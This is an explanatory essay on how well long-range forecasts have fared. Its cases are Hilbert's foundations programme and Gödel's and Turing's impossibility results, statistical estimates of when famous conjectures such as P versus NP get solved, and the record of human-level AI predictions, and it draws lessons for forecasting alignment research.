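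Hilbert also wanted a mechanical way to answer mathematical questions. In a 1928 textbook, he and his former student Wilhelm Ackermann posed the decision problem, which was to find a procedure that determines whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid, meaning true under every interpretation of its symbols. With such a procedure, a mathematician could find out whether a statement follows from a list of axioms without having to think of a proof.

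### How near they thought they were

Hilbert had thought he was close before. In 1905 he published a sketch of a direct consistency proof, and Henri Poincaré objected that it was circular. In 1917 he believed that Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had essentially solved the problem in *Principia Mathematica* by reducing arithmetic to logic. By 1920 he had changed his mind and started again, with four axioms so weak that they did not even yield a = a. In 1922–23 he drew up an eight-stage plan that ran from simple logic through arithmetic to set theory and beyond, and he had already dealt with the first two stages.

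The next stages were harder because they involved phrases such as "there is a number", which range over infinitely many numbers. Hilbert proposed replacing "there is a number with property A" with a name for one such number. Each proof contains only finitely many of these names. He would first let them all stand for 0 and check the lines of the proof. If a line came out wrong, he would use it to find a better value for one of the names, then check again. If this process always stops with every line correct, no proof can end in 0 ≠ 0.

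In his 1924 dissertation, Ackermann tried to carry this out for analysis, the theory of real numbers that underlies calculus, but his proof contained an error. John von Neumann corrected the proof, but his version covered only a system without induction, the principle that something is true of every natural number if it is true of 0 and if, whenever it is true of one number, it is true of the next. Ackermann then devised a new procedure. At a congress in Bologna in 1928, Hilbert claimed that Ackermann and von Neumann had proved number theory consistent, and that the proof for analysis lacked only an elementary theorem of finiteness. The whole proof depended on this missing theorem, which stated that the process of correcting values always stops.

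Some mathematicians doubted Hilbert's forecast. Brouwer had observed in 1927 that by Hilbert's own standard nothing was yet secure. Hilbert then had him removed from the board of *Mathematische Annalen*, Germany's leading mathematical journal, which by Glasman's account ended Brouwer's public career. The forecast lost its main critic at about the time Hilbert was most confident. In England, G. H. Hardy said in a 1928 lecture that there was of course no general decision procedure, and that this was fortunate because mathematicians would otherwise have nothing to do.

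In September 1930 Hilbert spoke in Königsberg to the society that du Bois-Reymond had addressed. He recalled that the philosopher Auguste Comte had given the chemical composition of the stars as an example of something science would never discover, and that Kirchhoff and Bunsen had found a way to determine it a few years later. In the passage, which *Visibility Theory* (2026) reprints, Hilbert concluded that Comte had failed to find an unsolvable problem because there are none. One case is weak evidence for such a general claim. The day before the speech, Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem in the same city.

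### How Gödel's theorems blocked the proof

Gödel began by turning formulas into numbers. He gave each symbol a code and used the codes as exponents of successive primes. If the code for "0" is 1 and the code for "=" is 2, the formula 0 = 0 becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the formula from 90. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number the same way. Because checking a proof is mechanical, "x is the number of a proof of formula number y" is a relation between whole numbers, like "x is divisible by y". Any system T that contains enough arithmetic can express it.

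He then built a formula about itself. Take this formula, which has a gap for a number n:

"No number is the number of a proof of the formula that results from putting n into the gap of formula number n."

This formula has its own number, b. Putting b into the formula's gap gives a new formula, G. By construction, G is true exactly when T has no proof of the formula that results from putting b into the gap of formula number b. That formula is G, so G is true exactly when T has no proof of G.

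If T had a proof of G, that proof would have a number, and T could prove by calculation that the number belongs to a proof of G. T would then also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. So if T is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is therefore true. The core of the first theorem is that a consistent system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved.

For the second theorem, Gödel noticed that the reasoning in the last paragraph can be carried out inside T. Let Con be the formula "no number is the number of a proof of 0 = 1", which expresses T's consistency. T therefore proves "if Con, then G". If T also proved Con, it would prove G, which no consistent T can do. So a consistent T cannot prove Con.

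Hilbert wanted a proof of T's consistency by weaker, finitary means. A proof within T itself would have reassured nobody, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. But if T contains all the finitary methods, then a finitary proof of T's consistency would also be a proof in T, and no such proof exists.

The argument assumes that T contains every finitary method. Gödel's 1931 paper left open that some might lie outside T, and Paul Bernays, Hilbert's chief collaborator, also thought the point unsettled. Von Neumann, who had heard Gödel in Königsberg and worked out the second theorem independently, had no such doubts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that since about 1934 almost everyone has accepted that ordinary arithmetic contains all the methods Hilbert's school had counted as finitary, though a few philosophers still defend ways around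 the result. Von Neumann also found a counterexample to Ackermann's second procedure, so even the part of the work that Hilbert had called finished in Bologna rested on a mistaken proof.

### The decision problem

Gödel's theorems left the decision problem open, because a mechanical method might still sort provable statements from unprovable ones. Producing such a method would prove that one exists, but proving that none exists requires a definition that covers every possible method. There was no accepted definition until Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed one in 1936. Turing defined a mechanical method as one that a simple machine could carry out by reading and writing symbols on a tape according to a fixed list of rules.

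A modern version of Turing's argument uses programs. Suppose a program H could determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Write another program, D, which takes the text of a program P and uses H to determine whether P stops when given its own text. If P stops, D runs for ever, and if P runs for ever, D stops. When given its own text, D would then stop if and only if it runs for ever, which is impossible, so H cannot exist. Turing also showed how to translate such questions about machines into formulas of logic. A decision procedure for logic would answer those questions too, so it cannot exist either.

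Gödel and Turing ruled out a single system or procedure that would answer every mathematical question. A question that one system cannot settle may still be settled in another. For example, T cannot prove its Gödel sentence G, but a larger system that adds Con, the statement that T is consistent, as an axiom can. Dougherty-Bliss and colleagues therefore put it a little too strongly when they write that Gödel and Turing proved Hilbert's "no ignorabimus" wrong in general. Hilbert's belief that mathematicians will answer each question somehow is still neither proved nor refuted, and it may stay that way because it has no date.

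### What survived

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent, using methods beyond arithmetic. Roughly, he ranked every proof and showed that any proof of a contradiction could be turned into another of lower rank, and that one into another, without end. If the ranks were whole numbers, this would clearly be impossible, because every countdown from a whole number stops. Gentzen needed a longer scale. Its first rank above all the whole numbers is ω, and a countdown from ω also stops, because the first step down lands on a whole number. The scale continues through ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on towards a limit called ε₀. Gentzen thought it indisputable that every countdown on this scale stops, but this cannot be proved in ordinary arithmetic. MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics, lists Hilbert's consistency problem among those whose solution only some mathematicians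 accept.

Zach finds it striking that Ackermann had already used similar countdowns in the 1920s and that Hilbert's school accepted them as finitary. The school had no definition of "finitary", so it could not tell how much of its progress met its own standard.

The programme also produced proof theory, the study of proofs as mathematical objects, and Turing's machine became the basis of the theory of computation. Zach (2006) notes that Gödel found incompleteness while trying to prove analysis consistent, which was Hilbert's goal. Ernst Zermelo, who gave set theory axioms in 1908, thought a consistency proof essential, but mathematicians still build on a version of his axioms without one. Glasman suggests that set theory survived without this proof partly because Hilbert had already defeated its opponents socially. It surely also helped that nobody has found a contradiction in those axioms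 in more than a century of use.

### Three problems in the wrong order

According to a popular story, Hilbert made a more specific forecast about three unsolved problems in a lecture in 1919 or 1920. He expected to see the Riemann hypothesis proved in his own lifetime. He thought the youngest people in the room might live to see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, the claim that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. But he said nobody present would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Rodion Kuzmin proved that 2^√2 is transcendental in 1930. A proof of Fermat's last theorem followed in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open, so the order so far is the reverse of the one Hilbert predicted.

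*A formalization of the Gelfond-Schneider theorem* (2026) repeats a milder version, in which Hilbert only thought the problem of 2^√2 unlikely to be solved before the other two. The best-known version is in Constance Reid's 1970 biography of Hilbert, which attributes it to Carl Ludwig Siegel, a student in Göttingen at the time. The evidence is thus one listener's memory, which Reid retold fifty years after the lecture. Siegel had worked on 2^√2 himself, which may have given him a reason to embellish the story.

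Another anecdote fits badly with this one. *Prime Obsession* (Derbyshire, 2003) repeats George Pólya's story that Hilbert, when asked what he would do if he could wake after sleeping for several centuries, said he would ask whether anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis. His answer suggests that he did not expect a proof within his lifetime, though he may have changed his mind between the two occasions. Hilbert did publish in 1900 that he thought the proof about 2^√2 would be very difficult, but he did not rank it against the other two. The story is probably true in outline, but its details deserve little weight. The Bologna claim is much better evidence about Hilbert as a forecaster, because he published it.

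### Leaving room for impossibility

The Bologna forecast would have been wrong with any later date, so a forecaster who gives a date for a foundation has to allow some probability that it cannot exist in the form people want. Suppose that, if a foundation exists, there is an even chance of finding it within 30 years, and that the chance per year stays constant. A forecaster who is certain it exists should give a median of 30 years. With a 10% chance that it is impossible, the median becomes 35 years, and with a 30% chance it becomes 54. If the chance is more than 50%, there is no median date.

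Years of failure should also raise the estimate. If q is the initial probability of impossibility, then after t years without success it should be

q / (q + (1 − q) × 2^(−t/30))

so someone who starts at 10% should reach 18% after 30 years and 31% after 60.

The right starting figure is a matter of judgement. Hilbert's two requests proved impossible, and so did one goal from the five fields that became mathematical, Dalenius's standard for privacy as he stated it. That makes three failures in seven cases. These cases aren't a random sample, but they make 10% look low. In alignment research, Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's second theorem, was an obstacle to some of MIRI's designs.

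The impossibility proofs were arguably themselves the advance, and Hilbert would have had some sympathy with this. He said in 1900 that proving a problem unsolvable settles it as properly as solving it does, and Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked So the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* quotes his view that a problem's value depends on "the gain which science obtains" from it. By that measure, the decision problem was one of the best questions of the twentieth century. A forecaster in 1928 could have been right that someone would settle it within ten years but wrong that someone would find a decision procedure. Forecasts about alignment should also distinguish between settling a problem and finding the hoped-for solution.

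The reply is less comforting to someone who needed the guarantee. After an impossibility proof, people have to find a weaker goal that is still worth reaching, and the time this takes varies widely. Dwork and her colleagues had a substitute for Dalenius's standard within the year, and Gentzen's proof came five years after Gödel's paper. Cryptographers waited 33 years for a substitute after Shannon showed that perfect secrecy needs impractically long keys. Mathematicians could wait because they went on using set theory in the meantime, and they had already changed its axioms once, when Russell found a contradiction.

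## Waiting times for famous conjectures and the P versus NP forecasts

Mathematicians usually know who posed a conjecture and when someone settled it, so the wait between an exact question and its answer is fairly easy to measure. Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof he had worked out with the company's AI. Specialists in computer-checked proofs certified it a day later, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If other mathematicians accept the proof, the wait was 167 years, and the three problems in the story about Hilbert's lecture were solved in the reverse of the order he predicted.

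Since 2010 several people have used lists of such waits to estimate the odds for problems that are still open. Their favourite example is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check the 44,850 pairs in a proposed group, but nobody knows a much faster way to find such a group than trying every group of 300.

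More exactly, P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can decide in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains those for which every "yes" has a certificate, such as a list of the 300 friends, that a computer can check that quickly. Most specialists believe the two classes differ. Kurt Gödel raised the question in a letter to John von Neumann in 1956, Stephen Cook stated it precisely in 1971, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer.

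### Counting the problems that are still open

Suppose that three of five conjectures took 10, 30 and 60 years to settle, and the other two are still open after 20 and 40 years. The median wait for the settled conjectures is 30 years, but that leaves out the two open ones, one of which has already taken longer.

Statisticians handle this with a survival function, S(t), the share of problems still open t years after someone posed them. The Kaplan-Meier method estimates it by counting each open problem up to its current age. At 10 years, one of the five problems is solved, so S drops to 4/5. Only three problems have a record reaching 30 years, and one of those is solved then, so S drops to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. At 60 years, the only problem with a record that long is solved, and S drops to zero. S first drops below one half at year 60, so the estimated median is 60 years, twice the first answer.

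A simpler model assumes that every open problem has the same chance of falling each year, whatever its age. If that yearly rate is λ, then

S(t) = e^(−λt)

and the half-life, the time after which half of the problems have fallen, is (ln 2)/λ. To estimate λ, divide the number of solved problems by the total number of years that all the problems, solved or not, have spent open. In the example that is 3/160, or about 1.9% a year, for a half-life of 37 years. The two methods disagree badly here because five problems are far too few.

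The mean wait under a constant rate is 1/λ, which is longer than the half-life because a few very long waits raise the average. A rate of 1% a year gives a mean of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years. People who quote "a hundred years" for mathematical conjectures do not always say which they mean.

### Three estimates

In December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland wrote in New Scientist that P versus NP had roughly a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. They based this estimate on how long 18 now-solved mathematical problems had remained open. A reader objected on the magazine's website that leaving out unsolved problems could bias the result. A letter writer later argued in the magazine that there were now far more mathematicians, with better tools, so the old waiting times might not apply to new problems.

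Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, took both objections seriously. They started from Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and dropped 16 they could not date. Mathematicians had proved or disproved 60 of the remaining 144 by January 2012, leaving 84 open.

The number of new conjectures on the list grew by about 2% a year, which makes the first objection stronger than it looks. Most of the conjectures are therefore fairly young, and a young conjecture can be among the solved ones only if it was solved quickly. If the true rate of solution were 1% a year, Hisano and Sornette's equations would give a median wait of about 23 years for the solved conjectures alone, a third of the true half-life.

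To find the rate, they simulated lists of conjectures and compared them with the real one. They left out waits of under 20 years because the list seemed to be missing many of those, which left 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones. Among constant rates, 1% a year fitted best. That rate also passes a quick check that isn't in their paper. If the number of new conjectures grows by 2% a year and 1% of open ones are solved each year, the solved share should settle at 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, which is close to the 34% in the data (42 out of 122).

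The third estimate comes from Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page from AI Impacts, which gathers evidence for forecasts about AI. The group took conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, updated their status in 2020, and applied the Kaplan-Meier method. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the result closely. The fit excludes the last point, at 750 years, because the Kaplan-Meier curve had reached zero there and the spreadsheet could not take its logarithm.

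With a half-life of 117 years, an open problem has about a 6% chance of being solved in the next ten years (1 − 2^(−10/117)) and a 26% chance in the next fifty. At 1% a year, which is a half-life of 69 years, the chances are 10% and 39%. Both estimates come from Wikipedia, so their rough agreement does not confirm either one. The difference between the two half-lives gives some idea of how much the estimate depends on the method.

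### Where the 41% came from

Hisano and Sornette's final best guess was that P versus NP had a 41% chance of being solved by 2024, which seemed to show that New Scientist had been only a little optimistic. They write that they combined the 1% rate with the growing number of mathematicians, but do not show the calculation.

A simpler calculation gives exactly their figure. From 1971 to 2024 is 53 years, and 1 − e^(−0.53) is 0.41. But this is the chance that a problem posed in 1971 is solved by 2024, and by 2012 P versus NP had already gone unsolved for 41 years. For a problem still open in 2012, the same model gives 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11%. Letting the rate grow by 2% a year from 2012 raises this only to 13%, so growth in the number of mathematicians can hardly explain the gap.

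New Scientist's estimate may have the same fault. If Arbesman and Courtland counted from 1971, their 50% figure would mean only that about half of their 18 problems had been solved within 53 years. For a problem still open at the end of 2010, a 50% chance of being solved by the end of 2024 requires a rate of about 5% a year, five times the rate Hisano and Sornette found.

Nobody solved P versus NP by 2024, so New Scientist's forecast has a Brier score of 0.25 and the 41% forecast scores 0.17. The corrected 11% would have scored 0.01. These scores are weak evidence about the models, because they rest on a single outcome and an event with a 41% chance is more likely not to happen. The arithmetic error is a better reason to distrust the two published numbers.

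### Whether a problem's age matters

Under a constant rate, a conjecture that has been open for 300 years is as likely to be resolved next year as one posed last month. Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, a post written with Kenneth Regan, compares this with a rule that uses the problem's age. If you come across a problem at a random moment in the time it stays open, there is an even chance that you are in the middle half of that time. If a quarter of the time has passed, the problem will stay open for another three times its present age, and if three quarters have passed, it will stay open for another third of its age. So there is an even chance that the remaining wait is between a third of the problem's age and three times its age.

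If P versus NP dates from Gödel's letter, it was 63 years old in 2019, and the rule gave it an even chance of being solved between 2040 and 2208. The rule also gives a problem of age t a chance of t/(t + T) of lasting at least T more years. If P versus NP began in 1971, it was 55 years old in 2026, so its chance of being solved was 15% within ten years and 48% within fifty. Both chances are higher than a constant 1% a year would give. For problems older than about 87 years, the rule gives longer waits than the 1% rate does, and the difference grows with age.

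The rule's weak point is its assumption that a researcher first hears of a problem at a random time in its history, when researchers often hear of a problem because it is new. Regan heard about P versus NP in 1979, when it was eight years old by Cook's date, and the rule would have given him 75% confidence in a solution by 2003. Lipton heard about it within months of its appearance, and for him the rule failed much more badly.

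Age may also matter because any list mixes easy problems with hard ones, and the easy ones tend to be solved first, so long survival is some evidence of difficulty. Hisano and Sornette also tried a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve and the yearly chance of a solution eventually declines. They could not tell from the data whether it fit better than a constant rate. With their values for the log-normal curve, a 55-year-old problem has a 10% chance of being solved within ten years and 37% within fifty, almost the same as with the constant rate. For a 200-year-old problem, the chances are only 6% and 25%. The choice of curve therefore makes little difference for P versus NP, though it would for the oldest conjectures.

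### Asking the specialists

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled people three times on when they expect P versus NP to be resolved. For the first poll, *The P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2002), he wrote to theorists and posted to their newsgroups, and exactly 100 people replied. He published the second in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* (Gasarch, 2012) and the third in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (Gasarch, 2019).

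| Expected date of a solution | 2002 poll | 2012 poll | 2019 poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| 2020–2029 | 13 | 17 | 26 |
| 2030–2049 | 15 | 23 | 34 |
| 2050–2099 | 17 | 38 | 21 |
| After 2100, or never | 17 | 63 | 40 |
| No date given | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| All respondents | 100 | 152 | 124 |

The columns for 2012 and 2019 add up to slightly less than their totals because Gasarch's counts by decade do not quite match his sums. His later articles also do not list seven people who answered 2100–2110 in 2002, but still include them in the total for after 2100.

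All 17 people who named a date before 2020 in the first poll were wrong, but that isn't a terrible result for the group. At 1% a year, a problem open at the start of 2002 had a 16% chance of being solved before 2020, so it was reasonable for about one person in six to expect an early answer. Each person gave a date without a probability, so nobody can calculate a proper score for any of them.

In 2012 the share expecting a solution before 2100 fell from 62% to 53%, and only two people expected one before 2020. In 2019 the share rose to about two thirds, which amazed Gasarch, who knew of little or no progress since the previous poll. Part of the rise may be due to his switch from email to a web survey, in which almost everyone felt obliged to give an answer. He also suspected that more non-experts had taken part. Among respondents known to have thought seriously about the problem, 55% expected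 a solution before 2100, compared with 69% of the others. Twenty-six people expected a solution in the 2020s, a forecast that runs to the end of 2029.

### Dates that moved

Some respondents had made earlier forecasts. As a graduate student in the mid-1970s, Michael Sipser predicted a solution by the end of the century and bet Len Adleman an ounce of gold on it. He told Gasarch in 2002 that he had paid up, that he would give the problem another 25 years, until about 2025, and that he would make no more bets. Jim Owings had also expected, in 1975, a solution by 2000, and now doubted that it would come within fifty years, if ever. Jeff Hirst remembered saying in the mid-1980s that the problem would be solved by 1990 "for sure", and his new date was 2100. Among those who still expected an early answer, Juris Hartmanis chose 2012 and László Lovász chose 2017.

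Paul Beame recalled in the 2012 poll that a magazine had quoted Sipser and the mathematician Ron Graham in 1986 about the expectation that the problem would be solved by 2000. Graham had said a proof within three years would not surprise him. Beame offered even odds on a solution within the next 40 years, because the problem was then 40 years old. Forty years is the middle of the range that Lipton and Regan's rule gives.

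Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, had answered "2050" in 2002, adding that the solution might come in 5 years or 500. For the 2019 poll he wrote, "It's a Poisson distribution so I'll always say 50 years in the future." In a Poisson process, events happen at a constant average rate, so a forecaster should indeed move the date one year later every year. A median of 50 years corresponds to a rate of about 1.4% a year.

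A moving date therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, and even Sipser's record is weaker evidence than it looks. If P versus NP had a half-life of 25 years, it would have had a 25% chance of surviving from 1975 to 2025, compared with 74% under Bergal's half-life of 117 years. The problem's survival is about three times as likely under the slower rate, which is some evidence for that rate but not conclusive. Judging whether someone who always says "fifty years" is well calibrated would require their answers for many problems.

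People are also inconsistent about rates. In 2002, Bob Tarjan estimated the half-life of P versus NP at 25 to 50 more years, but said he wouldn't bet on a solution before 2100. Even a 50-year half-life implies about a 74% chance of a solution by then. He may have disliked betting, and he also said that nobody could make intelligent guesses about the question.

Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, declined to give a date. He was unsure even of the order of magnitude, writing "decades, centuries, millennia, who knows?" He agreed with the physicist David Deutsch that nobody can make decent probabilistic predictions about an event that depends on knowledge that doesn't exist yet. That argument is a fair objection to the precision of a figure like 41%. It is less convincing as an objection to assigning any probability, because someone who can't choose between decades and millennia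 should still think a proof next year is unlikely.

### P versus NP at the end of 2026

P versus NP is still open. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (3 December 2026) says that the Clay Mathematics Institute lists it as unsolved. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a related conjecture about algebraic calculations that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers have long regarded Valiant's conjecture as a warm-up for P versus NP. The Anthropic paper, quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, does not claim to settle P versus NP.

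Specialists disagree about how much closer this brings an answer. In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, Fortnow (2026) wrote in June that he didn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by people or machines. To prove that P and NP differ, someone must rule out every possible fast algorithm, including ones that work for no reason anybody can see, and he knew of no viable approach. A commenter replied that Turing had ruled out every possible algorithm for the halting problem with a simple proof, and another answered that ruling out only the fast ones is much harder. In December, after the proofs of Valiant's conjecture, Fortnow still told readers of Computational Complexity not to expect AI to settle the question soon. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Aaronson, however, felt for the first time that a proof might not be far off.

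In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) also grades his own forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. In 2006 he thought, wrongly, that someone would prove it by 2011. In 2016 he predicted a proof by 2026, and he counts that as right because OpenAI's system produced one that year. In January 2026 he predicted a proof by 2046. He calls that forecast literally right but really wrong, because he had expected a wait of 10 to 20 years and it took seven months. A deadline forecast can come true and still badly mislead anyone who plans around the expected wait.

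### Which problems get onto the lists

All the estimates of waiting times depend on which problems people remember. Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list lacked many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to settle, because a problem usually becomes famous by going unsolved for a long time or by playing an important role. Those omissions make waits look longer than they are. Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it, which would make waits look shorter. Nobody knows how far the two biases cancel out. The far end of the AI Impacts curve is also based on very few problems.

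The growing number of mathematicians is harder to allow for. More people should mean shorter waits, and Regan guessed in 2002 that people had already spent as many hours thinking about P versus NP in thirty years as they had about Fermat's last theorem in more than three hundred. But the number of new conjectures grew about as fast as the world's population, which Hisano and Sornette used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians, so the number of people available for each new problem may have changed little. They also found that the total number of solutions grew by about 3.5% a year, faster than the number of conjectures. If each conjecture had a constant yearly chance of being solved, the two should eventually grow at the same rate, so that chance may have been rising. They did not think their data could show this, or support any meaningful conclusion about the true distribution of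 waits. If AI systems go on proving old conjectures as they did in late 2026, a rate taken from earlier centuries will be too low.

### What an exact statement leaves undone

AI Impacts collected its data partly to help forecast AI research. Bergal suggests using the waits as a starting estimate for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that those resemble problems in mathematics. Most of alignment lacks the exact statements that conjectures on Wikipedia have, and lacks their agreed standard for what would count as a proof. The half-lives of 69 and 117 years therefore cover only the step from a definition to a theorem, and finding the definition would take additional time.

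Famous conjectures may be too pessimistic a comparison for that one step. Lists of great open problems leave out routine theorems, and some of the theorems that alignment needs could turn out to be routine once the definitions exist. But a theory of alignment would probably need more than one theorem. Suppose it needed three, each as hard as a typical famous conjecture, and people worked on all three from the start. If each had an independent 1% chance of being proved per year, the median wait for the last proof would be about 158 years, compared with 69 for a single theorem.

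Hisano and Sornette also counted disproofs as solutions, so their waiting times end when someone proves or disproves a conjecture. The answer may not be the one people hoped for, as with Hilbert's decision problem.

Even an exact question can be answered without telling people what they wanted to know. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. It is in NP, and a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Sariel Har-Peled pointed out in the 2002 poll that someone might find an algorithm for SAT whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the input, but with a constant so large that the algorithm would be useless for any formula of reasonable size. That would prove P = NP and win the million dollars, but it would not help with practical problems such as finding 300 mutual friends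 on Facebook.

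## How long-range forecasts of artificial intelligence have scored

Mathematicians seldom publish predictions of when a theorem will be proved, but people have been publishing dates for human-level artificial intelligence since 1950, and some of those dates have passed. These predictions are the longest forecasting record in AI, the field alignment belongs to, although they are about building machines rather than developing theories.

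### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a database of 257 AI predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled from the literature at the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave some idea of when a machine would match human abilities.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the year itself if a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, and the median answer for a survey. Some people had predicted only a superintelligent machine, or one slightly below human level. He did not adjust their dates, because the two kinds of prediction were about equally common.

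Predicted dates for the arrival of AI varied widely. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives a standard deviation of 26 years, excluding dates beyond 2100. But many forecasters expected a similar wait. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The waits in 15 forecasts that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert and non-expert forecasts were indistinguishable.

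They also tested the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the forecasts, and only 12 of these (22%) put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The cluster around twenty years is less foolish than it looks, for the same reason that Fortnow could sensibly keep saying "fifty years" about P versus NP. If AI had a constant chance of arriving each year, with a half-life of 20 years, there would have been a 12% chance that it still hadn't arrived by 2012, 62 years after Alan Turing made the earliest forecast that Armstrong and Sotala cite. Its absence in 2012 is therefore evidence against a 20-year half-life, but doesn't rule one out.

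The 15 failures are also a one-sided sample. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so forecasts could be shown to be too early but not too late. Forecasts of a finished theory of alignment will have the same problem until someone finishes one.

### The misread spreadsheet

The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, a post for AI Impacts, points out that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Eight columns recorded how the forecaster had arrived at the date, such as by a causal model or a philosophical argument. One of these, "expert authority", appears to mark forecasts that relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. It had 62 entries, the same as the number of experts in the paper, which suggests that the paper used this column to identify experts.

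The classification counted AI researchers as non-experts if they gave reasons for a date. It put Marcus Hutter, a theorist of AI, among the non-experts and the journalist Brad Darrach among the experts. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, appeared in both groups.

Sotala (2016) confirmed this in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. He had coded the data one way, and through a misunderstanding the paper treated them as something else. He noted that Grace could catch the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data. By then the 2014 paper had repeated the finding.

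Grace published Armstrong's reanalysis of the forecasts by occupation. Among researchers who work on artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities), 54% of forecasts put it 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the forecasts in the last group were for more than 75 years ahead. The groups seem to differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse".

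Differences in forecast dates can't show which group is more accurate. People who think human-level AI is near have more reason to work on it and to publish a date, so experts may have been optimistic before they became experts. The database added to this bias because a whole survey counted as one forecast, while someone who published often could count several times. The same selection probably affects forecasts by people who work on a theory of alignment.

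### The Dartmouth summer

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months of the next summer studying artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence "can in principle be so precisely described" that a machine can simulate it. Because this is a claim about formalisation, the proposal is also a precedent for forecasts of a theory. The researchers hoped for "a significant advance" in getting machines to do at least one of four things: use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, or improve themselves.

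Armstrong and colleagues argue that this would have looked like the most reliable forecast available at the time. Shannon had founded information theory, Rochester had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer, and all four had experience with what machines or mathematical models could do. They had divided the problem into parts and offered simple models of some of them. They knew that exhaustive search was hopeless and that informal language differs from formal language. Computers could already do arithmetic that had required very skilled people, and nobody yet knew that getting a computer to understand an English sentence would be much harder.

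There were reasons for doubt even in 1955. Philosophers had long described how complicated the mind is. Formal models might have succeeded until then only because people had tried them on the easiest problems. The computer Rochester had designed had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected such a machine to be intelligent had to assume that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for intelligence.

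In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues judged that every task in the Dartmouth proposal had proved much harder than the proposal claimed, and that none was yet complete. Computers did later learn to use language well, but more than sixty years after the 1956 workshop. The proposal's prediction of "a significant advance" is too vague to score. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to Dartmouth with the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, and a generous judge could count that as such an advance, although they had done most of the work beforehand.

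The proposal failed mainly in its reasoning. The researchers understood words like "concept" informally and could capture part of that understanding in a small formal model. They seem to have inferred that larger models would capture the rest. Anyone who has formalised a toy version of an alignment problem might make the same inference.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, made better predictions than the Dartmouth group. In *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he described a pattern in AI research of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and expected it to continue. He also argued that computers would struggle with ambiguity and context. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions astoundingly prescient, and say that by any reasonable standard the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable.

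Dreyfus was also vague. He expected decent chess programs to be a long way off. A program beat him two years later, but Belle didn't earn its Master rating until 18 years after his forecast, so whether he was right depends on what "decent" means. Armstrong and colleagues also chose their cases because they were famous, which would tend to leave out outsiders who were wrong about AI in 1965, since they are less famous than Dreyfus.

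### Why so few old forecasts can be scored

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how far it could trust forecasts of ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence in old forecasts and concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from them.

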